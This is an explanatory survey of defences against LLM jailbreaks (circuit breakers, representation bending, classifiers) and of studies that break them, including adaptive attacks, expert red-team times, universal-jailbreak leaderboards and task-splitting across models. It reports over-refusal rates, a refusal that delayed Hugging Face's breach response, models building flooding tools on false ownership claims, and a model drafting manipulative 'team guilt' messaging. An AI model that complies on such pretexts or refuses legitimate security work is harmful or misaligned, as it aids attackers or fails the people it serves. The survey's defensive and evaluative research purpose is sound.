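Circuit breakers hardly changed the models' general ability in the original study. On MT-Bench, which measures how well a model follows instructions, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3 from 8.05 to 8.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama 3.

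False refusals rose more noticeably. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Zou and colleagues point out that Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

Harder tests showed a much larger loss of helpfulness. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published Llama 3 circuit breaker answered only 52.4% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while ordinary Llama 3 answered 92.0%.

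The same model did as well as ordinary Llama 3 on XSTest. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because Zou and colleagues had trained the model on XSTest questions as part of the retain set.

Rerouting seems possible without the high refusal rate. Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own Llama 3 circuit breaker on different data, and it answered 89.2% of the harmless prompts. Attacks succeeded only slightly more often, 8.6% of the time on average compared with 8.0% for the published model. The choice of training examples probably explains much of the difference in refusal rates.

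### A stronger attack on the same models

Within two months of the original paper, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-tested both published models in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They used an improved version of one of the original attacks, which alters the numbers that a model receives in place of words. Their attack success rate was 100% on both models, whereas Zou and colleagues had measured 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3.

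Part of the increase comes from a change in how success was counted. The improved attack alone raised the success rates several-fold, to 57.2% and 51.7%. The rates reached 100% when the researchers also generated 20 answers for each request and checked whether any was harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch.

The attack requires direct access to the model's internals, so it mainly concerns models whose weights anyone can download. It also isn't specific to circuit breakers, since Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate on three other models with the same method. Their result is best read as a correction to the claim that circuit breakers could withstand such an attack, and it provides little evidence about what someone can do through a chat window.

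### Human attackers

Li and colleagues had red-teamers attack the model through a chat window, where they could see only its replies. They used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, and each person had up to 30 minutes per request. If an attempt failed or only partly succeeded, a second person could try, and a third sometimes replaced an answer that a reviewer had rejected. An answer counted only if both a human reviewer and a language model judged it harmful.

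Besides circuit breakers, the defences they tested included latent adversarial training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats a model as two parts in sequence, g(f(x)), where f turns the text x into activations and g turns those into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training alters x and trains the model to behave well anyway. Latent adversarial training alters the activations, f(x), so the model is trained to resist interference with its internal state.

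Another defence, DERTA, trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. All four models in the table are versions of Llama 3 8B. In the middle column, a request counts as broken if any of six automated attacks succeeded on it.

| Defence | Automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
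| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% in the original paper | 70.4% |

Representation rerouting did best of the four defenses against human attackers, but they still broke it about half the time. Successful attacks on it took 13.9 minutes on average. Cygnet did better than plain rerouting in automated tests but worse against human attackers.

Li and colleagues advise against comparing the columns directly. The human red-teamers could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successes on HarmBench took more than one turn, whereas each automated attack had a single turn. Some of the automated attacks had access to the model's weights, which the red-teamers lacked. Zou and colleagues had said they were focusing on single-turn conversations, so the human results exposed a gap in the defence more than a mistake in the original measurements.

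The study also gives no human success rate for ordinary Llama 3, so it cannot show how much the circuit breaker helped.

Several red-teamers thought the rerouted model responded to particular terms and not to the meaning of the conversation, which may be one reason for the failures. If they were right, the training had partly linked the breaker to the vocabulary of harmful text, which is easier to get around than the content. One also complained that this interfered with legitimate questions on related topics. One red-teamer wrote that Cygnet resisted fictional framings better than other models but still gave some harmful answers when asked to play certain characters.

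*D-Judge* (2026) reports a later automated test of five multi-turn attacks on Llama 3 8B. The attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time on average without a defence and 17.0% with a circuit breaker. The circuit breaker therefore gave some protection in longer conversations, even though its designers had concentrated on single turns.

### Attacks that adapt

The most damaging result came in October 2025, when *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and 100% of the time against circuit breakers on HarmBench.

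These attacks were adaptive, meaning they used feedback from the defended model to improve. The one that broke the circuit breaker used a second language model to propose prompts, scored the results and trained that model to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues allowed a lot of computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The 100% success rate is therefore a fair measure of how circuit breakers hold up against a determined and well-equipped attacker, but it overstates what a casual user could do.

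Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that train on existing attacks, and they blame these defences' failures on poor generalisation from those attacks. That description does not fit circuit breakers very well, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers precisely to avoid depending on known attacks. However, they chose their training settings using a fixed set of attacks from HarmBench, so known attacks had some influence on the design.

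Other kinds of safeguard did little better. Nasr and colleagues also tested four separate classifiers that try to detect malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. Their attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The researchers still consider such classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

### Why fixed attacks can mislead

A fixed test set contains attacks written before the defence existed, usually to break an older model. Blocking them shows only that those attacks no longer work, but a real attacker who fails will try something else.

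Even blind repetition makes a low success rate less reassuring. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of working, which is close to the original average for Llama 3, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87

Attempts on the same request are not independent, and some requests may resist every variation of an attack. But an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than one who repeats the same attack at random.

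Image classifiers had this problem before language models did. Nasr and colleagues describe a decade of defences that looked strong when published, until variations on known attacks broke them. They conclude that testing can show that a serious attempt failed to break a defence, but can never prove the defence robust. A result is therefore more convincing when the attempt was more serious.

The same thing happened recently to JBShield, another defence that relies on a model's internal representations. The standard GCG attack had a reported success rate of 0% against it, but *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an attack designed around its detection rule that succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. The researchers then built a replacement that checks several layers for consistency and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. The success rate was 7%, with 13 times as much computation.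 The 7% figure is more informative than the original 0% because it comes from an attack aimed at the defence.

### Drawing a clearer boundary

Much of the work since 2024 has tried to reduce false refusals. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) traces the problem to harmless questions that are close to harmful ones, such as what a drug does to the body. The activations for these questions lie among those for harmful questions, so rerouting disrupts both.

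Their method keeps the two original losses and adds a third:

L_sep = average of ReLU(cos(rep_new(xᵣ), rep_M(x_b)))

In this formula, xᵣ is a refusal of a harmful request, x_b is a borderline but harmless question with its answer, and rep_new is the activation in the model under training. The training moves most harmful activations towards those for refusals. Keeping the refusal activations at right angles to those for borderline harmless answers therefore also keeps the harmful activations away from the harmless ones.

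Lu and colleagues also retrained ordinary circuit breakers on multi-turn conversations, which made for a fairer comparison. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Measure | Undefended | Circuit breaker | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of one multi-turn attack | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| False refusals on XSTest | 6.8% | 23.6% | 8.4% |
| False refusals on OR-Bench | 8.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| False refusals on PHTest | 13.7% | 52.0% | 28.7% |

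Retraining the circuit breaker on conversations clearly helped against multi-turn attacks, but it then refused half of the harmless prompts in PHTest. X-Boundary gave the same protection with far fewer false refusals, although it still refused twice as many PHTest prompts as the undefended model. On Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, the same attack succeeded one or two percentage points more often against X-Boundary than against the retrained circuit breaker, but X-Boundary again refused far fewer harmless prompts.

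Separating harmful and harmless activations may have its own limits. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for diagnosing model safety, found an extremely large distance between the two groups in models such as Gemma 3 27B, and argues that such a gap leaves the model with too little detail to judge borderline requests. *DeepSight* observed existing models and did not experimentally vary the distance, so it does not show that X-Boundary's training causes the problem, but it does give a reason to check borderline questions carefully after any training of this kind.

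### Representation bending

Yousefpour and colleagues changed the losses more extensively. Their method, representation bending, trains a new model M′ against the original M with

L = ½‖vₛ‖ − α‖vᵤ‖ − β · sim(Aᵤ) + γ · KL(M | M′)

The terms do the following:

- vₛ is the change in activations on safe text. Training keeps it small.
- vᵤ is the change on unsafe text. The minus sign rewards a large change.
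- sim(Aᵤ) is the average cosine similarity among the new activations for unsafe prompts. Rewarding it pushes the model towards one consistent refusal instead of random nonsense.
- KL measures how far the model's predicted words have shifted on safe text, and training keeps that small as well.

The constants α, β and γ weight the terms. Rerouting stops pushing an activation away from the original once the two are at right angles, but the second term here has no such stopping point.

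Averaged over eight kinds of attack, the success rate on Llama 3 was 3.1%, compared with 8.0% for the published circuit breaker. On Mistral it was 3.3%, compared with 11.7%. The Llama 3 model also answered 89.2% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, close to the original model's 92.0%.

The strongest kind of attack alters a model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent the prompt. Yousefpour and colleagues' version succeeded 21.7% of the time against the published Mistral circuit breaker and 2.5% of the time against the Mistral model with representation bending. Schwinn and Geisler had already reached 100% on the same circuit breaker with a stronger version, so a stronger attack on the representation-bending model could also succeed far more than 2.5% of the time.

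Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes still produces gibberish, that the results can be sensitive to the choice of constants, and that further training on unsafe data brings the harmful content back. They tested only open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

### Combining defences

Circuit breakers may be more useful when combined with other defences. *D-Judge* describes a defence of the same name that rewrites a model's answers without changing their meaning. Many automated attacks use a judge to score each answer and decide what to try next, and the rewriting makes those scores less useful. Against the five multi-turn attacks on Llama 3, rewriting alone reduced the average success rate to 10.7%, and combining it with a circuit breaker reduced the rate to 3.0%. Rewriting would probably do less against a human attacker, who can judge the answers without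 an automatic score.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed dangerous material from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, then combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. The combination resisted tampering better than earlier methods. Filtering the data addresses a weakness of circuit breaking, which leaves dangerous knowledge in the model.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) shows that weakness in test models that hide an ability unless the user gives a password. Rerouting made the hidden ability much harder to recover, and even fine-tuning mostly failed to recover it. But the ability was still there, and removing the adapter undid the rerouting. Anyone who has the weights may be able to do the same, which is a problem for open models in general.

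### Do leading developers use them?

There seems to be no public report of a leading developer using representation rerouting in its main models. Gray Swan AI offered Cygnet through a website and an API in 2024, but the company is much smaller than the leading developers.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards that its members, leading AI developers, use or study. Its chapters on training and monitoring cover refusal training, classifiers and linear probes, but do not name circuit breakers. They mention changing a model using information about its internal workings only as a research direction. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also uses a probe.

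The Forum gives a likely reason when it discusses experimental ways of removing dangerous abilities from models. Developers rely more on safeguards added after deployment because they can implement and assess these more reliably. A company can retrain a classifier or move its threshold without touching the main model, while adjusting a circuit breaker means changing the model itself and then checking that the rest of its behavior still works.

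Nearly all the published tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones that leading developers sell. A larger model might separate harmful from harmless content more cleanly, which would make rerouting more precise. But it might also be better at expressing harmful content in ways that the training examples did not cover.

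## How do the safeguards of today's leading models compare?

The safeguards of leading models differ greatly. In July 2026, researchers tried the same set of known attacks on four flagship models. The attacks reliably broke two of the models, for a few hundred dollars or less, and never broke the other two. Skilled attackers can still break strong systems within hours, whereas some earlier models took them only minutes. The differences seem to depend mostly on how much each developer invests in safeguards, and for which subjects, and much less on how capable the model is.

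### One set of attacks for every model

The AI Security Leaderboard is the most detailed of these comparisons. Timm and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, along with three slightly older models from the same developers.

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are for technical details with little legitimate use and don't mention a purpose. Outside experts reviewed these, and the researchers revised any that could pass for ordinary science. The other half are less technical but make the harmful aim obvious.

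Of the 67 building blocks for the attacks, 23 carry the request itself, for instance inside a story or an unfinished document, and the rest add to it or disguise it. Together the blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Running all 1,500 on every request would have been too expensive, so they narrowed the field in stages:

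1. Each combination faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least four to continue in that domain.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

An attempt succeeded only if all three automated graders agreed that it had.

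### Two strong systems and two weak ones

The table counts a combination if it was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

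Expertise made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. The success rates of the expert and random searches were closely correlated across the domains (0.93), which suggests that the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding new kinds of weakness.

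Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which came before the two strongest models, also had no universal jailbreaks. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in the other four domains.

The researchers also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 never gave harmful help, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each gave it for one request, and Grok gave it for 15. Gemini therefore looked as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol on plain requests, and the difference between them appeared only under attack.

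The leaderboard covers four developers, and some other developers' models have weaker safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an earlier FAR.AI study, reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. One public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked on it unchanged. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the leaderboard's harmful requests.

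### What a zero means

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random tries does not mean that none exists. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 0.003, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. In a pool of 100 million combinations, a 0.3% rate would mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

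The expert's 500 failures make such a high number less likely, because expert choices did much better than random ones on Grok and Gemini. However, the expert did not tailor the combinations to any particular model.

The graders' miss rate of 23.6% could also hide universal jailbreaks. If the graders missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76%, only just enough to count as universal. In biology they missed 33%, so the same jailbreak would score 67% and not count. The zeros for biology are therefore less reassuring than they look. However, the graders probably don't miss the same share of every jailbreak's successes, since they found the ten biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3.

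The miss rate may also be too low. People checked 400 responses from Gemini and Grok 4.3. The graders had marked about half of these as successful jailbreaks, probably a larger share than in the full test. People judged 58 of the 206 marked as failures to be real jailbreaks. The check was more reassuring for the stronger developers, as people found no jailbreaks in 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

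### Turning success rates into dollars

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the amount spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Ten near-copies of one trick count as ten discoveries, and the average can't be calculated when none are found.

Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tries combinations one at a time. The attacker screens each one on 8 requests, tests it on up to 103 if it passes, and stops at the first that proves universal. The expected cost is

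cost = c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (n / W) · D

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the average chance that a combination passes the screen, and n is the number of combinations. W is the sum of their chances of passing both tests, so the attacker has to try roughly n / W combinations. D corrects for duplicates.

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and 10% of combinations pass the screen. Each combination then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts on average. If n is 1,000 and W is 10, the attacker tries about 100 combinations, which costs 0.02 × 17.5 × 100 = $35 before the correction.

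To correct for duplicates, the researchers measure how similar two combinations are:

overlap = building blocks in both / building blocks in either

They leave out any blocks that every combination shares. Two jailbreaks with four blocks each, three of them in common, have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. If both are equally likely to pass the tests, they count as 2² / (2 + 2 × 0.6) = 1.25 distinct jailbreaks instead of 2. D is then 2 / 1.25 = 1.6, which raises the $35 to $56.

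This correction is debatable. Someone picking jailbreaks at random from the pool would find a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones resembled each other. The correction makes more sense as a way to credit a developer whose failures share a cause and could be fixed together.

By this formula, breaking Grok costs $102 to $206 in the four domains other than biology, and breaking Gemini costs $307 to $581. An attacker who skipped the screen would pay far more, up to $954 for Grok and about $6,200 for Gemini.

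When the researchers found no universal jailbreak, they set W to about 3, using the same 95% reasoning as for the 0.3% above. This gives the lower bound of about $14,200. The bound is the same in every case where they found none, including biology for Grok and Gemini, so readers can't use it to rank the strong systems.

The advertised gap of "over a hundredfold" compares a simple average for Grok with this lower bound. Applying the full formula to every model gives a median cost across the five domains of $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. Breaking the strong systems then costs at least 87 times as much as breaking Grok and at least 36 times as much as breaking Gemini. Changing the formula's settings changes the dollar amounts but not the ranking.

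FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an even lower figure of $24 for Grok's cyber domain. This is presumably another simple average, because the full formula gives $206. The statement also says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. That overstates the result, because the $58 applies to a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology.

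### Which safeguard did the work?

The leaderboard tests whole systems, so it can't show whether refusal training, a classifier or a probe stopped an attack. An appendix to the report offers a clue. It gives the share of plain harmful requests that each developer's API, the interface through which other software uses a model, rejected before the model wrote anything. These are averages over both kinds of request:

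| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 88% |

Biology is the only domain in which all four APIs rejected most requests, and the only one in which the random search found no universal jailbreak for any model. This suggests that separate filters provided much of the protection, at least for Grok and Gemini, which were easy to jailbreak in other domains.

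GPT-5.6 Sol's API rejected few requests about chemistry, radiological and nuclear threats, or explosives, yet the researchers found no universal jailbreak in those areas either. Something other than prompt filtering must have stopped those attacks, perhaps refusal training or a check on the answer. The table covers only plain requests, and a filter that catches those may miss disguised ones.

Claude Fable 5's biology result reflects stricter safeguards than those now in use. Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

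### Do the models know that the requests are harmful?

Timm and colleagues checked whether the four models recognised the requests as harmful by asking each model to label every request as harmful or safe without answering it. Of the 1,440 labels, 1,439 were "harmful". Grok labelled one request about explosives safe.

The researchers also counted a request as "harmful" if the system blocked or refused the labelling task. Claude Fable 5's API had rejected every plain request in the other test, so the model's perfect labelling score may come largely from the API's filters.

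The result is more informative for Gemini and Grok, whose APIs rejected few requests outside biology. Both models labelled plain requests as harmful but helped with the same requests under a jailbreak. Even without a jailbreak, Grok helped with some requests it labelled harmful. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can recognise harm without refusing. However, the models labelled only the plain wording, so the labels don't show whether they still recognised the harm when a jailbreak disguised it.

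### A minimum standard

FAR.AI also proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on these attacks. To meet it, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily discovered version of the attacks from reliably producing harmful help in the five domains. A model that fails is open to attacks that other developers already stop with publicly described methods, though a model can pass and still be insecure.

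Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, because one may catch what another misses. These include filters on prompts and answers, probes on activations, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. They also recommend training models to prioritise developers' instructions over users', so that a user cannot turn off safety behaviour by redefining the model's role. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

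The standard's main weakness is that it includes no harmless requests, so a system that blocked everything would pass. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that avoids this problem by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

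The index tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open models without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because anyone running an open model can leave the classifiers out. So a gap between closed and open models may come from the added safeguards rather than the models themselves.

### Attackers who adapt

The leaderboard leaves out adaptive attacks like the ones that defeated circuit breakers. It also doesn't test agents. Each attack is one message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up.

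Multi-turn tests, in which the attacker keeps adjusting, can give very different results from single-turn tests. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares the two kinds of attack on 15 closed models. The success rate rose from 2.2% in single-turn attacks to 11.2% in multi-turn attacks for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro. Three of Amazon's Nova models, however, were harder to break over several turns.

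Reasoning settings also affect how easily a model can be jailbroken. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 45 points. Timm and colleagues ran most models at high reasoning levels, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak. They initially screened the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at a medium level, so the difference in settings should not have favoured those two.

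### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own experts attack models and adapt as they go. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute had still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

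Xander Davies, who works on red-teaming at the institute, gave the underlying times in a talk that month. The earlier model took about 10 minutes to jailbreak, because the team already knew of a public attack that worked on it. The later one took more than seven hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and two models are too few to establish a trend.

According to the same talk, the time needed to break a model's safeguards depends heavily on the subject. One model took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests but only 10 minutes for other harmful ones. The time also varies between developers. Some of their latest models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

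Davies credits the gains to targeted work such as separate classifiers, not to models becoming more capable. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly more robust. A model's score on a hard science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

The jailbreak times reported in 2026 are for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

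The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent. These jailbreaks worked through long agent tasks, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

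FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This can be consistent with the institute's results, because OpenAI changed the safeguards after the institute's tests and the institute's experts could adapt their attacks. But the results show that breaking such a model can cost less than $14,000, since six hours of an expert's time would cost $1,200 even at $200 an hour. The $14,000 bound applies only to someone searching at random with FAR.AI's tools.

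These times don't clearly show whether safeguards improved between 2025 and 2026. The tests covered different subjects, and Davies points out that attackers develop better methods whenever defenders make progress. A model that takes six hours to break in 2026 may therefore have stronger safeguards than one that took seven hours in 2025.

### The newest models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for models released since FAR.AI's test. Gray Swan is the company that made Cygnet, the model with circuit breakers. Its benchmarks use single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and measure the chance that one attempt succeeds. These are the results from November 2026:

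| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model is still easier to break than OpenAI's. On chemical weapons, an attacker would succeed about once in 18 attempts against Gemini 4 Neon and once in 71 against GPT-6.2 Astra. The table can't show whether the gap has narrowed since July, because it counts single successful attempts, which achieve much less than a universal jailbreak. The tracker's newest reports cover only OpenAI and Google models, so they don't show how Claude Fable 5.2 compares.

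Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November in which people attacked 24 anonymous models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This 38-fold range is good evidence that the models' safeguards still differ greatly when attackers can adapt their attacks instead of using a fixed list.

Rankings can change quickly, however. In August, *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), from the security company F5, ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on F5's own leaderboard, in line with FAR.AI's results. In a later version of the leaderboard, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High ranks third and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh. SpaceXAI may have improved its safeguards considerably in a short time, but a high rank on F5's test doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would resist the attacks FAR.AI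 used.

A system's behaviour can also change without a new model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers on the same biology prompts between 6 October and 5 November. Most results barely changed, but in early November the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%.

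## Which failures can a better filter not repair?

A better filter cannot repair a failure that depends on something outside the text it reads, such as what the user learned in another conversation or whether the user owns the computer they want to test. A filter that covers only weapons will also miss harassment. No filter helps once somebody has the model's weights and runs the model without one. Monitoring accounts, checking identities and keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data reduce these risks, but each has gaps.

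Many of the failures described so far are ordinary errors. A probe that misses requests written as stories might improve with more stories in its training data, and a classifier that blocks questions about cleaning products can learn to allow them. We can separate such errors from built-in limits by asking whether an expert with unlimited time, reading exactly what the filter reads, would judge the text correctly. Better training might fix the filter if the expert would, but not otherwise.

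### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose someone wants the bakery's secret biscuit recipe. They ask the chatbot one day which spices the bakery buys, and a week later what the usual baking time is for thin biscuits. Each answer is harmless, and the person uses them to work out the recipe at home. An exchange classifier can catch content scattered within one conversation, but here no single conversation contains the recipe.

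The pieces can also come from different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, had a capable model do the difficult but harmless part of a task and a weaker model with less refusal training do the easy but harmful part. In one test, the goal was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded on at most about 3% of the 300 tasks alone, but together they succeeded on 43%.

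Claude wrote only ordinary code, so nobody had to jailbreak it, and a perfect filter on its answers would have blocked nothing. The exact figures matter little now because the models are old and GPT-4 graded the results, but the reason the method worked does not depend on the models' age.

A more recent test suggests that splitting a task helps most against well-guarded models. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 harmful biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and safety-trained models refused. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% when asked directly, 18.7% under the best ordinary jailbreak, and 50.6% when the researchers split the questions into innocent-looking parts. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were guesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, was slightly easier to exploit with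 ordinary jailbreaks (88.7%) than by splitting (82.0%).

Brown and colleagues also used AUC to measure how well Llama Guard 3 could distinguish parts of harmful tasks from parts of acceptable ones. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on split tasks and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. Training could therefore correct some of the weakness, but split tasks remained harder to detect than jailbreaks.

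*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three ways of giving nine models the same two harmful tasks, one about phishing and one about an incendiary device. An attempt succeeded if it produced at least half the components on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when one prompt contained every part, 26% when the parts came one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. Splitting the tasks made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two tasks are enough to show that the weakness exists in several model families, but too few to show how common it is.

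### The same words from different people

A request to look for weaknesses in a website can be worded the same whether it comes from the site's owner, a tester the owner hired, or a thief.

Real attackers exploit this. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, analyses prompt logs that attackers' software had left on computers. Often a user simply claimed to own the equipment or to be taking part in a security contest, and the model complied. The group found no sophisticated disguises in the logs.

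A user with little programming knowledge asked a model for tools to flood a server with traffic, supposedly to test the protection on a home network. The model asked some questions and then built the basic tools. It began to object only later, when the user's remarks suggested control of nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

Another log looks much the same from the model's side but seems to come from honest work. A researcher in a private bug bounty gave the model a list of the systems that the rules allowed them to test, and documented more than 40 findings with its help. In other cases, Cisco Talos could not determine whether a claimed client existed, even with the full logs.

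A better model would have avoided some of these mistakes. The operator of a bulk-mail system claimed the recipients were former members of the operator's own website. The model accepted this, although the data sets carried the names of unrelated companies. An expert reading the log would have noticed the contradiction. In other logs, models demanded written proof of permission and refused to continue without it.

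A better filter cannot catch a consistent lie. Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same request, and 950 are professional testers while 50 are criminals posing as testers. Identical text gets an identical score, so whatever threshold the filter uses, it will either let through all 50 criminals or turn away all 950 testers.

The logs do not show how often false claims work, because Cisco Talos could study only people careless enough to leave logs behind, and it gives no overall refusal rate. Refusing everyone can also hinder legitimate security work. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that in July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in when its main cloud model refused to analyse the evidence, which delayed the company's response to the break-in.

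### Harms that are not on the list

A Constitutional Classifier for chemical weapons leaves harassment to the main model's refusal training, which a persona can weaken. A character who bullies or manipulates the user may therefore pass a persona-agnostic safeguard without any attempt to evade it.

The bulk-mail operator's logs contain an example of manipulation that no weapons filter would stop. The model planned a mobile game campaign that exploited a political rivalry in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Its notes describe using "team guilt", and some drafts included unsupported claims that one side was losing. The logs don't show whether anyone sent the messages.

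Developers can add harassment and manipulation to the list. But *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that nobody can know the full set of harmful aims in advance, so nobody can specify it to a monitor.

A longer list also means more false positives. Suppose a developer runs a separate classifier for each kind of harm, and each wrongly blocks 0.05% of conversations, about the rate at which Anthropic's production system refused real traffic. With 100 classifiers that make independent mistakes, the share of harmless conversations blocked would be

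1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Classifiers for harms that depend on context, such as threats, would probably do worse. Some harm also develops too slowly to be visible in one conversation. Isak and Dressman give the example of a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusion over weeks or months.

### When somebody else holds the weights

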